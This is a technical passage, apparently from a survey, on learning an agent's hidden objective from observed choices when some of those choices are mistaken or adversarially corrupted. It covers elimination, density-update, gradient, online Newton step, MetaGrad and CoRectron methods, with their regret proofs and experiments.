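Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel's learner uses the axis of the narrowest circular cone around the remaining candidates and has a bound of O(d⁴ log T). All of these rules require heavy computation. Cai and colleagues estimate that the padded centroid takes on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round.

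### One wrong choice

The attending physician again has w* = (0.8, 0.6), and the menu in every round is e1 = (1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1). The resident knows that neither weight is negative, so K_1 is a quarter of the unit disc. Its centroid is about (0.42, 0.42), and the two treatments tie under those weights. Suppose the resident breaks the tie in favour of e1, the better treatment, and the physician mistakenly picks e2.

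The resident now keeps only candidates with w₂ ≥ w₁. This eliminates w*, under which e1 is worth 0.2 more than e2. Since K_t can only shrink, w* cannot be added back later.

From the second round on, the physician makes no mistakes and always picks e1. The resident uses the plain centroid.

| Round | Estimated advantage of e2 over e1 | Recommendation | Agent's action | Loss against the best action |
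|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | e1 | e2 (mistake) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | e2 | e1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.17 | e2 | e1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.08 | e2 | e1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.04 | e2 | e1 | 0.2 |

Each correct choice removes the part of the set that is farther from w*. The set flattens against the line w₁ = w₂, the edge the mistake created, but can't cross it. The centroid always lies inside the set, so the estimated advantage of e2 roughly halves in each round but never reaches zero, and the resident recommends the wrong treatment every time. After 1,000 rounds R* is about 200, although the physician made only one mistake, with a gap of 0.2. So for this algorithm, no bound on R* in terms of the agent's errors can hold.

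Grünbaum's theorem still applies in every round, and the volume shrinks as before. The proof fails at the step that bounds the loss by the width of K_t, because that step requires w* to be in K_t. Here the width in the direction of the cut tends to zero while w* stays 0.14 away from K_t.

The resident also gets no warning, because a plane through the centroid always leaves at least 37% of the set, so the set never becomes empty. A learner that kept the full cone of objectives consistent with each choice could notice a contradiction. If the physician later correctly chose (0.9, 0) over e2, that would require w₂ ≤ 0.9w₁, which no remaining candidate except zero satisfies. This would show that some choice was wrong, but not which one. If 5 of 1,000 choices are wrong, there are more than 8 trillion possible combinations to consider. Oki and Sakaue's method avoids this search by restarting when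 it detects a contradiction.

A drawback of the full cone is that every mistake eliminates w*. A cut from a single comparison eliminates w* only if r_t is negative, and it was not negative in round 2 of the earlier four-round example.

### Where the mistake count comes from

Researchers first repaired elimination in contextual search and pricing. In both problems, the learner sees a vector u_t, picks a number, and learns only whether ⟨w*, u_t⟩ is higher or lower. For example, a rental platform sees an apartment's features, sets a price, and learns whether the customer books. The loss in contextual search is often the distance between the number and ⟨w*, u_t⟩, while the loss in pricing is the missed revenue.

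The oldest related problem is a game Stanislaw Ulam described in the 1970s. One player thinks of a number between 1 and n, and the other tries to find it by asking whether it is at most a, for different values of a. Up to C of the answers may be lies. Mathematicians then worked out how many questions the guesser needs when C is known in advance.

In *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (2020), Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues introduced the count of false answers to contextual search. They took it from a 2018 paper by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme on multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with random rewards. An adversary can change the feedback arbitrarily in C rounds, which is harsher than flipping answers at random. The learner doesn't know C. The corruption count C for actions follows the same model.

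### Waiting for more contradictions

If the learner knows that at most c answers are false, it can delete any candidate that at least c + 1 answers contradict. Only false answers contradict w*, so w* survives. It is hard to find a plane that removes much of the set but no candidate with c or fewer contradictions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that in three dimensions, there may be no such plane parallel to an earlier comparison, however many answers the learner collects.

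The algorithm queries the same centroid until it has 2d(d + 1)c + 1 answers, then cuts once in a new direction. A counting argument shows that a safe plane exists.

1. Place 2d points close to the centroid, one on each side along every axis. Every answer contradicts at least one of them, so one of these points has more than (d + 1)c contradictions.
2. Consider the candidates that the learner must protect, those with at most c contradictions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in their convex hull is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. An answer that contradicts an average must contradict at least one of its members, so no point in the hull has more than (d + 1)c contradictions.
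3. The point from step 1 therefore lies outside the hull, and some plane separates it from every protected candidate. This plane passes near the centroid, so it removes a constant fraction of the volume.

When C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies of this procedure, called layers, each of which can tolerate about log T false answers. In each round, the algorithm draws layer j with probability 2^(−j). If 2^j is at least C, layer j receives at most one false answer in expectation and almost certainly stays within its limit. Layers that the algorithm draws more often may receive too many false answers and delete w*. To correct them, the algorithm also applies each layer's cuts to every layer it draws more often. This works only if the adversary decides which answers to falsify before learning which layer the algorithm drew.

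The theorem gives regret O(d³ log(dT) · log T · (log T + C)) for the distance loss and a fixed probability of failure. The bound grows linearly with C, and it is polylogarithmic in T when there are no false answers. The running time grows faster than any polynomial in T.

### Lowering a candidate's weight

Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, lower the weight of candidates that an answer contradicts instead of deleting them. The weights form a probability density over the candidates.

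For a tolerance ε, the learner names the ε-window median, a number y_t such that the candidates that predict more than y_t + ε/2 have the same total weight as those that predict less than y_t − ε/2. After the answer, the learner multiplies the weights on the side that agrees with the answer by 3/2 and those on the other side by 1/2, and leaves the weights within the window unchanged. The total weight remains 1 because the two sides had equal weight.

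One wrong answer now does limited damage. If w* and a rival that predicts the wrong answer start with equal weight, that answer can leave w* with a third of the rival's weight. One correct answer to a similar question makes them equal again, and a second gives w* three times the rival's weight.

The proof follows the total weight of the candidates within ε/2 of w*.

- A false answer at most halves it.
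- An honest answer in a round where the learner was off by at least ε multiplies it by 3/2, because all of these candidates are on the right side.
- An honest answer in any other round does not reduce it.

Suppose there are L honest rounds in which the learner was off by at least ε, and let m be the initial weight near w*, roughly (ε/2)^d. Since the weight can never exceed 1, m × (1/2)^C × (3/2)^L ≤ 1. Taking logarithms gives approximately

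L ≤ 1.7C + 2.5d ln(2/ε).

Each false answer can therefore undo the progress of about 1.7 rounds in which the guess was wrong and the answer was true. In one dimension this is Ulam's game, and the guesser makes O(C + log n) wrong guesses without knowing C.

Setting ε = 1/T gives a distance loss of O(d log T + C). As Paes Leme and colleagues quote it, the earlier result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues becomes O(d³ log³ T + C log² T) at this tolerance, but the original theorem also multiplies the C term by d³. As in the coin-flip example, a term linear in C is unavoidable. The method's weakness is its running time, because the answers cut the space of candidates into as many as T^d regions and the learner has to track all of them.

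A second algorithm in the same paper runs in polynomial time. It names the number ⟨ŵ_t, u_t⟩, where ŵ_t is the centroid of the density, and multiplies the weight of each candidate w by

1 + (1/3) σ_t ⟨u_t, w − ŵ_t⟩,

where σ_t is +1 if the number was too low and −1 if it was too high. Candidates far from the cutting plane gain or lose the most. This keeps the density log-concave, which rules out separate peaks and makes the centroid easier to compute.

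The bound is O(d log T + C₁), where C₁ is the total size of the adversary's shifts to the true values, rather than the number of shifts. If the adversary shifts the value by 1/T in every round, there are T shifts but C₁ is 1. A small shift can reverse an answer only when the learner's number was already close to the true value, and then the update hardly changes the weight near w*.

### Pricing, and the cost of not knowing C

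Pricing is harder because a price slightly above the customer's valuation loses the whole sale. A seller that kept posting the median would price just above the valuation in many rounds and lose those sales, even with an almost perfect estimate.

A 2025 pricing method by Gupta, Guruganesh, Paes Leme and Schneider runs C + 1 parallel copies of an algorithm designed for honest answers. If each answer goes to only one copy, C false answers can affect at most C copies, so at least one copy still has correct information. Oki and Sakaue summarize the method's regret as O(C) times the regret without corruption, or O(C d log log T) for pricing. Each additional false answer therefore adds more to the regret bound when the horizon T is longer.

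*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, preprint, July 2026) gives the first bound for contextual pricing that separates the corruption C from the horizon T. When the seller knows C, the regret is O(Cd + d² log T), which is an improvement if C grows faster than log T.

Their seller explores with the window median and stores each vector, together with the price it posted, in one of 2k + 1 evidence sets. Once a new vector is nearly a linear combination of the vectors in each set, each set gives an estimate of the valuation with a small margin of error. The seller sorts the lower ends of these estimates and posts the (k + 1)-st largest. If at most k sets contain a bad entry, this price is never above the valuation and at most 1/(4T) below it. The number k must be of order C + d log T, because early prices that were far from the valuation spoil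 a set just as false answers do. Each set needs O(d) entries, so filling them all takes O(Cd + d² log T) rounds.

If the seller doesn't know C, a randomized version adds a term of order d log² T to the regret bound, which then holds with high probability. Castiglioni and Stradi also prove by contradiction that some such term is necessary. Even if d = 1 and every customer has the same valuation, no randomized seller that doesn't know C can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/T for every C, a regret of O(C) plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T.

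1. Let the customers value the product at 1/2 and answer honestly. Every price above 1/2 loses a sale, so the seller can post only a few high prices, fewer than any multiple of log² T in the long run.
2. Split the rounds into about log T intervals. In at least one of them, the number of high prices grows more slowly than log T.
3. Now let the valuation be 1, and suppose this interval starts after s rounds. The adversary falsifies answers in the first s rounds so that the valuation appears to be 1/2. It also picks s rounds at random within the interval, whose length is a fixed multiple of s, and falsifies the answers there if the price is high.
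4. With so few high prices in the interval, the random rounds cover all of them with probability greater than 1/T. The seller then sees exactly what it would see at a valuation of 1/2. It posts low prices throughout the interval and loses at least 1/2 each time. The corruption count is only 2s, so a long enough interval makes the loss exceed the guarantee.

A seller who may have received false answers must occasionally test higher prices, and each test risks losing a sale. Contextual search with the distance loss does not carry this risk, so the density methods do not need C in that setting.

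### Which repairs work for observed actions

In contextual search, the learner sees u_t before it guesses a number. With actions, the direction of the comparison is δ_t, which depends on the recommendation and therefore on ŵ_t, so the learner sees it only after recommending. This matters even when the agent never errs. A learner that knows u_t can measure the width of K_t in that direction, choose the padding to match, and split the padded set exactly in half, which gives regret O(d log d), independent of T. For actions, Gollapudi and colleagues get O(d² log d), but only if the learner may recommend a list of actions whose length is polynomial in d and its regret is measured against only the best action on the list.

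The window median does not carry over. An estimate that the learner fixes in advance would have to split the weight evenly in every direction, and even a uniformly weighted triangle has no such point. Grünbaum's theorem guarantees a less even split for log-concave densities, but multiplying weights by 3/2 and 1/2 doesn't preserve log-concavity.

Waiting for c + 1 contradictions doesn't require knowing the direction u_t in advance, because the learner queries the same centroid whatever u_t is. The layers are harder to adapt. When the drawn layer's set is narrow along u_t, the algorithm chooses which layer to follow by checking widths along u_t, so it must know u_t beforehand. The agent also acts after the recommendation, so an adversary might work out which layer produced it.

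Parallel copies and evidence sets both give the learner several answers to combine. When the answers are prices, a seller can put them in order and discard the extremes, but this doesn't work for actions with several attributes because they have no such order.

The centroid version of the density method does carry over, since it computes ŵ_t without using u_t. Sakaue lists it among methods for general convex losses that need only a direction received after the estimate. To apply it to actions, replace σ_t u_t in the update by δ_t divided by its length, and let ρ_t be r_t divided by the same length. The weight of w* then changes by a factor of 1 + ρ_t/3. Since ρ_t lies between −2 and 2,

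- ln(1 + ρ_t/3) ≥ 0.25ρ_t if ρ_t is positive;
- ln(1 + ρ_t/3) ≥ −0.55|ρ_t| if ρ_t is negative.

The total weight on candidates within 1/T of w* is at least (2T)^(−d) at the start and never exceeds 1. The positive ρ_t therefore sum to at most 4d ln(2T) + 2.2N, plus a constant, where N is the violation total after dividing by length. Each mistake adds at most 2 to N, so both R_obs and R* are O(d log T + C). The learner does not need to know C, so the pricing lower bound has no counterpart here. The learner sees the agent's choice whatever it recommends, and never has to accept a loss to run a test.

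In the quarter-disc example, the physician's mistake now lowers the weight of w* by less than 5%. The resident recommends e2 in rounds 2 and 3, with estimated advantages of 0.04 and 0.0004, and e1 from round 4 on. The total loss from the mistake is 0.4, instead of 0.2 in every later round.

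## Gradient methods: regret that grows with the square root of the agent's errors

The density method limits the damage from a mistake, but the learner must find the centroid of a weighted set of candidates in every round. A gradient method needs less computation. It stores one estimate and moves it a short way in the direction δ_t after each disagreement, without keeping a record of earlier choices. More elaborate versions also store a d × d matrix, and their R_obs grows only with the square root of the agent's total suboptimality, whereas the density bound is linear in the errors.

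### Gradient descent on the agent's choices

*Emulating the Expert* (Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, 2017, peer-reviewed) showed that the average error of its online-learning method falls in proportion to 1/√T. The full 2018 version adds a method based on online gradient descent, which also handles objectives with negative weights.

The learner charges each candidate w the loss ⟨w, x̂_t − x_t⟩, which is the amount by which w ranks the recommendation above the agent's choice. This loss falls fastest in the direction δ_t = x_t − x̂_t. After each round, the learner

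1. adds ηδ_t to its estimate, where the step size η is a small positive number;
2. replaces the result with the nearest candidate if it has left the set of candidates. This replacement is called a projection.

To see why this works, suppose the candidates are the vectors of length at most 1 and no two actions on a menu are more than 1 apart. The proof follows the squared distance from the estimate to w*:

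‖ŵ_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖ŵ_t + ηδ_t − w*‖² = ‖ŵ_t − w*‖² − 2ηr_t + η²‖δ_t‖².

The inequality holds because projecting onto a convex set that contains w* cannot increase the distance to w*. Solving for r_t and summing over all rounds cancels every distance except the first and the last. The first squared distance is at most 4, so

Σ r_t ≤ 2/η + ηT/2.

The step size η = 2/√T makes the right side 2√T. Since R_obs is at most Σ r_t, it is also at most 2√T. A learner that does not know T can use 2/√t in round t, which raises the bound to 3√T.

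The argument does not require x_t to be a good action. A mistake can make r_t negative, and the update then moves the estimate away from w*, but the equation already includes that change. The proof requires optimality only of the recommendation, which gives R_obs ≤ Σ r_t. The bound on R_obs therefore holds even if the physician picks treatments at random or an intruder writes every record. Adding D_T to this bound gives R* ≤ D_T + 2√T.

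Bärmann and colleagues point out that if an agent is always slightly wrong, but each observed action achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best available value, the recommendations also achieve at least that fraction on average in the long run. For example, a resident who watches a physician achieve 95% of the possible benefit will eventually do about as well or better.

In the example where elimination failed, the resident starts with the estimate (0.42, 0.42) and recommends e1, and the physician mistakenly picks e2. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves to (0.32, 0.52). The resident recommends e2 in the next round and loses 0.2, but the physician's correct choice of e1 moves the estimate back to (0.42, 0.42). The tie-break again favours e1, and the two agree from then on, so the total loss from the mistake is 0.2.

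With gradient methods, regret can grow with √T even when the agent never errs. For a million rounds, the recommended step size is 0.002, so moving the estimate by 0.4 takes at least 200 disagreements. Larger steps would move the estimate faster but would keep overshooting.

### Multiplicative weights and the cost of many attributes

If no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, the learner can change each weight by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Bärmann and colleagues divide x̂_t − x_t by its largest entry in absolute value, multiply the result by a step size, and reduce each weight by the corresponding percentage. A negative entry increases the weight. They then divide the weights by their sum to get the next estimate, so the method needs no separate projection.

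The multiplicative method's regret is at most 2K√(T ln d), where d is the number of attributes and K is the largest difference between two actions in any single attribute. Gradient descent in the same setting has a bound of order K√(dT). With 1,000 attributes, √(ln d) is about 2.6 and √d is about 32, so the multiplicative method has a clear theoretical advantage when there are many attributes.

### Experiments with customers, drivers and delivery tours

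Bärmann and colleagues simulated customers who choose among 50 divisible goods on a limited budget. All customers have the same hidden utilities, while prices and budgets change from round to round. The utilities add up to 1, so a loss of 0.06 is 6% of the value of owning everything. They compared multiplicative weights and gradient descent with a method that solves a linear program in every round to find the objective that best explains all earlier choices. The table gives the loss per round, averaged from the start to each of three points in time and over 50 random instances.

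| Method | 5 rounds | 50 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.06 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Gradient descent | 0.06 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Best fit to the past | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The best-fit method did much worse, although it uses all the data. It can fail completely even when the agent never errs. Suppose w* = (0, 1), and each menu contains (0, 1) and (a_t, 0), with a_t = 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The agent always takes (0, 1). After the first round, the estimate (0.5, 0.5) explains the choice as a tie, but on the next menu it ranks (1.5, 0) first. If the learner always picks an estimate that only just explains the past choices, it loses 1 in every round.

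With 1,000 indivisible goods, the gradient methods learned about as quickly. The multiplicative method's estimate never converged to the true utilities, and the sum of the absolute differences between them levelled off at about 0.1. But when the experimenters froze the estimate after 100 rounds, it still produced good recommendations for the remaining 900. The average of the first 100 estimates did much worse.

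A third test used an aggregated street map of Chicago and 60 simulated drivers, one every five minutes. When travel times on the busiest 5% of road segments gradually doubled and then returned to normal, the error hardly changed. When those times suddenly rose a thousandfold for about two hours, the error jumped and then fell quickly, but the average error after 60 drivers was still about eight times that of the undisturbed run.

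In these tests, each observed decision was optimal for the objective then in force, so they provide little evidence about mistakes. The closest case is a delivery company whose travel costs varied randomly by up to 10% and customer revenues by up to 20% in every round. The best tour for one round's costs may be suboptimal for the average costs, so it is imperfect evidence of them. The learner's average loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off above zero, because no fixed estimate could match an objective that changed every round.

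### The online Newton step

Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, however much it has learned there. The online Newton step, which Sakaue and colleagues adapted to this problem in their NeurIPS paper, shortens the steps in directions where the learner has already made many comparisons. It keeps a matrix H_t, the metric, and updates it after every round. Apart from constant factors, the update is

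H_t = H_{t−1} + δ_tδ_tᵀ,

ŵ_{t+1} = ŵ_t + c H_t⁻¹δ_t, followed by a projection.

Here δ_tδ_tᵀ is the d × d matrix of pairwise products of the entries of δ_t, H_0 is a multiple of the identity matrix, and c is a constant. The projection picks the candidate w that minimizes vᵀH_tv, where v is the difference between w and the updated vector.

Suppose H_0 is the identity and the resident has already disagreed with the physician about e1 and e2 a hundred times. The next such disagreement moves the estimate by only c/203 times δ_t. A first comparison between giving both treatments and giving neither would move it by c/3 times δ_t, because the earlier comparisons revealed nothing about whether the treatments are worth giving at all.

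The proof resembles the one for gradient descent, but it measures the squared distance to w* as (ŵ_t − w*)ᵀH_t(ŵ_t − w*). Two terms remain after summing.

- The steps contribute (c/2) Σ δ_tᵀH_t⁻¹δ_t. With one attribute, δ_t = ±1 and H_0 = 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T + 1), which is at most ln T + 1. Gradient descent has a fixed cost per round in its place, and these add up to ηT/2. With d attributes, the sum is of order d log T, because a large term also makes the metric larger in that direction and so reduces later terms. Call this total G.
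- The distances no longer cancel exactly, because the metric changes between rounds. Adding δ_tδ_tᵀ to it increases the squared distance by ⟨ŵ_t − w*, δ_t⟩², which is exactly r_t².

Setting η = 1/(2c) gives, up to constant factors and a term for the initial distance,

Σ r_t ≤ G/η + η Σ r_t².

If the agent never errs, r_t lies between 0 and some constant B, so r_t² ≤ B r_t. With η = 1/(5B), the last term is at most a fifth of Σ r_t. Subtracting that from both sides gives Σ r_t ≤ 6.25 B G, which is O(d log T).

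Sakaue and colleagues express the same idea as a choice of losses. In place of the linear loss, they charge each candidate w

−η⟨w − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ + η²⟨w − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩².

The learner's own estimate has loss zero, and w* has loss −ηr_t + η²r_t². The quadratic term makes the loss exp-concave, meaning that it has enough curvature along δ_t, relative to the square of its slope, for the online Newton step to guarantee O(d log T) regret. A linear loss has no curvature, and for general linear losses no method can guarantee regret below order √T.

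This method's regret bound matches that of the padded centroid, but it needs far less computation. Each round takes one optimization over the menu to find the recommendation, plus about d² operations for the metric and about d³ for the projection onto a ball. With 10 attributes, the metric and projection together take roughly 1,000 operations per round, regardless of the number of rounds. The padded centroid would take about 10²³ operations per round if there were a million rounds.

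### From squares to square roots

When the agent errs, r_t can be negative, so r_t² ≤ B r_t can fail. Sakaue and colleagues replace it with an inequality that holds for either sign of r_t.

- If r_t ≥ 0, then r_t² ≤ B r_t as before.
- If r_t < 0, then r_t² ≤ B|r_t| = B r_t + 2B|r_t|.

The absolute values of the negative r_t add up to the violation total N_T, so

Σ r_t² ≤ B Σ r_t + 2B N_T.

The paper uses D_T at this step, which is valid because N_T ≤ D_T. Its argument relies on |r_t|, so the bounds below also hold with the smaller N_T.

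If the learner keeps η = 1/(5B), substituting the new inequality gives Σ r_t ≤ 6.25 B G + N_T/2. The online Newton step therefore works without modification when the agent makes mistakes, but its bound grows linearly with the errors. If a physician loses 0.01 with each of a million patients, the second term can be as large as 5,000.

A smaller η reduces the effect of the errors but increases G/η. The right side of the second-order inequality is smallest when η = √(G/V), where V = Σ r_t², and it then equals 2√(GV). The learner cannot compute this η because V depends on w*.

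Suppose for a moment that it could achieve this balance anyway. Set B = 1, write Q for Σ r_t, and ignore constant factors. Whenever the balance calls for an η above the largest allowed value, the learner has to use that largest value, which adds a term of order G. The bound becomes

Q ≤ √(GV) + G.

If Q is negative, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, two substitutions finish the argument.

1. Replace V by its upper bound, Q + 2D_T, and split the root: Q ≤ √(GQ) + √(2GD_T) + G.
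2. The geometric mean √(GQ) is at most (G + Q)/2. Moving Q/2 to the left and doubling gives Q ≤ 3G + 2√(2GD_T).

Since G is of order d log T and R_obs ≤ Q, this gives the bound quoted earlier, O(d log T + √(D_T · d log T)). Researchers call the technique self-bounding because Q appears on both sides of the inequality and the right side grows more slowly with Q. The agent's errors affect the bound only through the sum of squares, which is under a square root.

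### MetaGrad: several step sizes at once

MetaGrad, a general-purpose method that van Erven and Koolen published in 2016, comes close to the best η without being given V. It runs several copies of the online Newton step in parallel. The first uses η = 1/(5B), and each later copy uses half the previous value. For a million rounds, 11 copies are enough. If the best η lies within their range, one copy is within a factor of two of it, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

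The copies share one recommendation. In each round, MetaGrad

1. averages the copies' estimates, weighting each by its η times a credibility score, and uses the average as ŵ_t;
2. recommends the best action under ŵ_t and passes the resulting δ_t to every copy;
3. multiplies each copy's score by e to the power of minus its loss, then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

The factor η in the average ensures that no copy can do much better than the shared estimate. For a copy whose estimate is w, let z be η⟨w − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩. Step 3 multiplies the copy's score by exp(z − z²), which is at most 1 + z because |z| is at most 1/5. The weighting makes the score-weighted average of z zero, so the total score cannot rise before rescaling. If one copy's total loss were far below zero, its score alone would push the total above 1. A copy's total loss can therefore be lower than the shared estimate's, which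 is always zero, by at most the logarithm of one over the copy's initial score. For a million rounds, this is at most about 5, which is small compared with d log T.

The algorithm doesn't use D_T or an estimate of it. The bound holds for every copy's η at once, including the one that suits the agent's actual errors, so we don't need to know which one that is. A refined version of MetaGrad also removes the need to know B or T in advance. The drawback is that each round requires about log T metric updates and projections, though still only one optimization over the menu.

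### What the bound allows

The next table uses d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, so d ln T is about 138, and sets all hidden constants to one. The linear column is d ln T + D_T, the kind of guarantee a single online Newton step gives.

| D_T | Average gap per round | Linear bound on R_obs | Square-root bound on R_obs | Square-root bound plus D_T, for R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 138 | 138 | 138 |
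| 100 | 0.0001 | 238 | 256 | 356 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,138 | 510 | 1,510 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,138 | 1,314 | 11,314 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 100,138 | 3,855 | 103,855 |

The square root starts to help once D_T exceeds d ln T. But plain gradient descent has a bound of √T = 1,000 on the same scale, whatever the agent does, so the bound that depends on D_T is lower only while D_T is below about 5,400. Beyond that point, MetaGrad's guarantee is little worse than gradient descent's, because it also has a bound close to √T for any sequence of choices. Later algorithms avoid the log T in the table, so the problem itself doesn't require it.

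The square root also matters when the learner studies a finished set of records instead of making recommendations. Suppose the menus and choices are independent draws from one distribution, and every gap is at most Δ. Sakaue and colleagues run MetaGrad through the records and average its estimates. On a new record, the expected suboptimality loss of this average exceeds that of w* by at most

O((d log T)/T + √(Δ · (d log T)/T)).

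With the numbers above and Δ = 0.01, this is about 0.0013. It tends to zero as the number of records grows, even if the agent keeps making mistakes. A regret bound linear in D_T would instead leave an excess proportional to Δ, however many records there were. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, AISTATS 2025, peer-reviewed) also gives an offline guarantee on the suboptimality loss that does not assume optimal choices.

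Such guarantees concern how well an estimate explains the agent's choices, not how good the recommendations based on it are. In the knapsack experiment, the averaged estimate was the one that led to poor recommendations.

### CoRectron: dropping the projection

The online Newton step and MetaGrad project their estimates back into a bounded set, which is often the slowest part of a round. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, preprint, March 2026) removes the projection. The recommendation and R_obs depend only on the direction of ŵ_t, so ŵ_t can become much longer than w* without affecting either. The earlier proofs needed a bounded estimate because they use r_t, which contains ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩. Sakaue's proof uses the agent's advantage ⟨w*, δ_t⟩ instead.

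The algorithm, called CoRectron, keeps the metric H_t, which starts at λ times the identity, and the sum s_t = δ_1 + … + δ_t. Its estimate is

ŵ_t = H_{t−1}⁻¹ s_{t−1}.

This vector also minimizes λ‖w‖² + Σ(⟨w, δ_i⟩ − 1)², where the sum is over past rounds i. Roughly, it is the objective under which each past choice scores one unit higher than the recommendation. The one-unit target is arbitrary, since a target of ten would only make the estimate ten times as long. A step size would also only rescale the estimate, so CoRectron has none to tune and needs only one copy, while MetaGrad needs 11.

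Sakaue calls the method improper because the estimate may be longer than any allowed objective. In the sense used so far, it is still a proper learner whenever ŵ_t is nonzero. In the first round ŵ_t is zero, but the learner can use any nonzero vector instead without affecting the proof.

The proof has three steps.

1. R_obs equals ⟨w*, s_T⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most (w*ᵀH_Tw*) × (s_TᵀH_T⁻¹s_T).
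2. The second factor is at most G. In round t it grows by (μ + 2ν − ν²)/(1 + μ), where μ = δ_tᵀH_{t−1}⁻¹δ_t and ν = ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩. The recommendation is best under ŵ_t, so ν is zero or negative and the growth is at most μ/(1 + μ). This equals δ_tᵀH_t⁻¹δ_t, the same term that the online Newton step adds up.
3. The first factor is λ‖w*‖² + Σ⟨w*, δ_t⟩². Let B now be a bound on |⟨w*, δ_t⟩|. Treating positive and negative terms separately, as before, shows that the sum of squares is at most B R_obs + 2B D_T.

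Combining these and solving for R_obs gives

R_obs ≤ B G + ‖w*‖√(λG) + √(2B D_T G).

Again, only the recommendation has to be optimal, and the learner runs the same algorithm whether or not the agent errs. This bound has explicit constants. If w* has length 1, actions are at most 1 apart, d = λ = 10 and there are a million rounds, then B = 1 and G is at most 92. The bound is then about 122 for an agent who never errs, 552 for D_T = 1,000 and 1,480 for D_T = 10,000.

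CoRectron extends the second-order perceptron, a 2005 method by Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile for sorting examples into two classes. Guarantees on the number of mistakes that method makes get worse when many examples lie close to the boundary between the classes. Guarantees on regret avoid this problem, since a wrong recommendation between two actions of nearly equal value adds almost nothing to the regret.

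A round takes about d² operations plus the optimization over the menu. The reduction in computation matters more when the agent's weights depend on circumstances. Suppose the weight of each of n attributes is a linear function of p facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure. The hidden objective is then an n × p matrix, and d becomes np. With 10 attributes and 10 facts, d² is 10,000 and d³ is a million. Sakaue also gives a version for nonlinear dependence, using kernels, in which round t takes about t² operations. The corresponding projection would typically take about t³.

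### How CoRectron performed

Sakaue tested this setting with simulated users who pick 5 of 10 items. Ten random numbers described the circumstances of each round, so with 10 items, d was 100. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 10 random seeds. Sakaue compared the methods at seven settings of the parameter that controls how cautiously each one updates.

At their best settings, the online Newton step and gradient descent had similar regret, more than twice CoRectron's. Gradient descent was the fastest of the three, and CoRectron was faster than the online Newton step at every setting. CoRectron performed well across the whole range of settings, whereas the other two did much worse when their updates were too large. The online Newton step had its lowest regret at a setting where it never needed to project, so skipping projections cannot by itself explain CoRectron's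 lower regret.

Sakaue then tested two kinds of mistakes. In the first test, the user chose the sixth-best item instead of the fifth-best, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1. In the second, random noise distorted the user's scores before the user chose. CoRectron had the lowest R_obs at every error level in both tests.

However, these tests leave out MetaGrad, the earlier method with the same kind of guarantee, because implementing and tuning it would have taken considerable work. The R_obs of all three methods tended to fall as the users made more mistakes, although the upper bound rises with D_T. Sakaue explains that worse choices are easier to match. The tests do not report R*, so they do not show how well the recommendations served the users' true preferences. The recommendations may have become worse while R_obs improved.

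## Detecting bad choices through contradictory rankings

A learner that uses a gradient method does not detect the agent's mistakes. It updates after every disagreement, and later choices have to undo any harm. On some menus, however, a wrong choice eventually contradicts the right ones, and the learner can treat the contradiction as proof of an error. Oki and Sakaue's ICML paper uses this idea in an algorithm whose regret bound grows with the number of mistakes but not with the number of rounds.

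### Menus that allow one-unit swaps

The algorithm requires each action to be a vector that lists how many units of each item the agent takes. Suppose the attending physician picks a team of assistants for each operation from the staff on duty. An action is then a vector of zeros and ones, with a one for each person on the team. The entry w*(i) is the value of person i to the physician, and a team is worth the sum of its members' values. If e_i is the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, then replacing person i with person j changes the team x into x − e_i + e_j.

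A nonempty set X of integer vectors is M-convex if it has the following exchange property. Take any two actions x and y in X, and any item i of which x contains more than y. Then there is an item j of which x contains less than y, such that

x − e_i + e_j and y + e_i − e_j

both belong to X. Two different actions can therefore always trade one unit for another so that each becomes more like the other and both stay on the menu. It follows that all actions in X contain the same total number of units.

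Several common menus have this property.

- The agent chooses m of the available items. If Ana is on team x but not on team y, then someone on team y is not on team x, and the two teams can trade these people.
- The agent divides a fixed number of identical units, such as hospital beds, among several wards, each with its own upper limit.
- The agent chooses a spanning tree, which is a set of cables that connects every building without forming a loop. Removing a cable splits the network in two, and any other spanning tree contains a cable that reconnects it. One can always find such a cable for which the reverse trade works too.
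- The agent picks one of two items. Oki and Sakaue point out that this is a simple model of preference feedback, in which people train a machine-learning system by comparing pairs.

An M-convex set consists of the integer points of what *Inclusion and Intersection Relations Between Fundamental Classes of Discrete Convex Functions* (2021) calls an integral base polyhedron. Every edge of this polyhedron points in the direction of a swap, e_j − e_i.

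The commuter's set of routes is not M-convex. If two routes have no road in common, replacing a single stretch of one with a stretch of the other leaves a gap in the route. The set of baskets a customer can afford is usually not M-convex either when items differ in price.

### The rankings behind one choice

On an M-convex menu, an action is best exactly when no single swap improves it. In symbols, x is best under w if and only if

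w(i) ≥ w(j) whenever x − e_i + e_j is on the menu.

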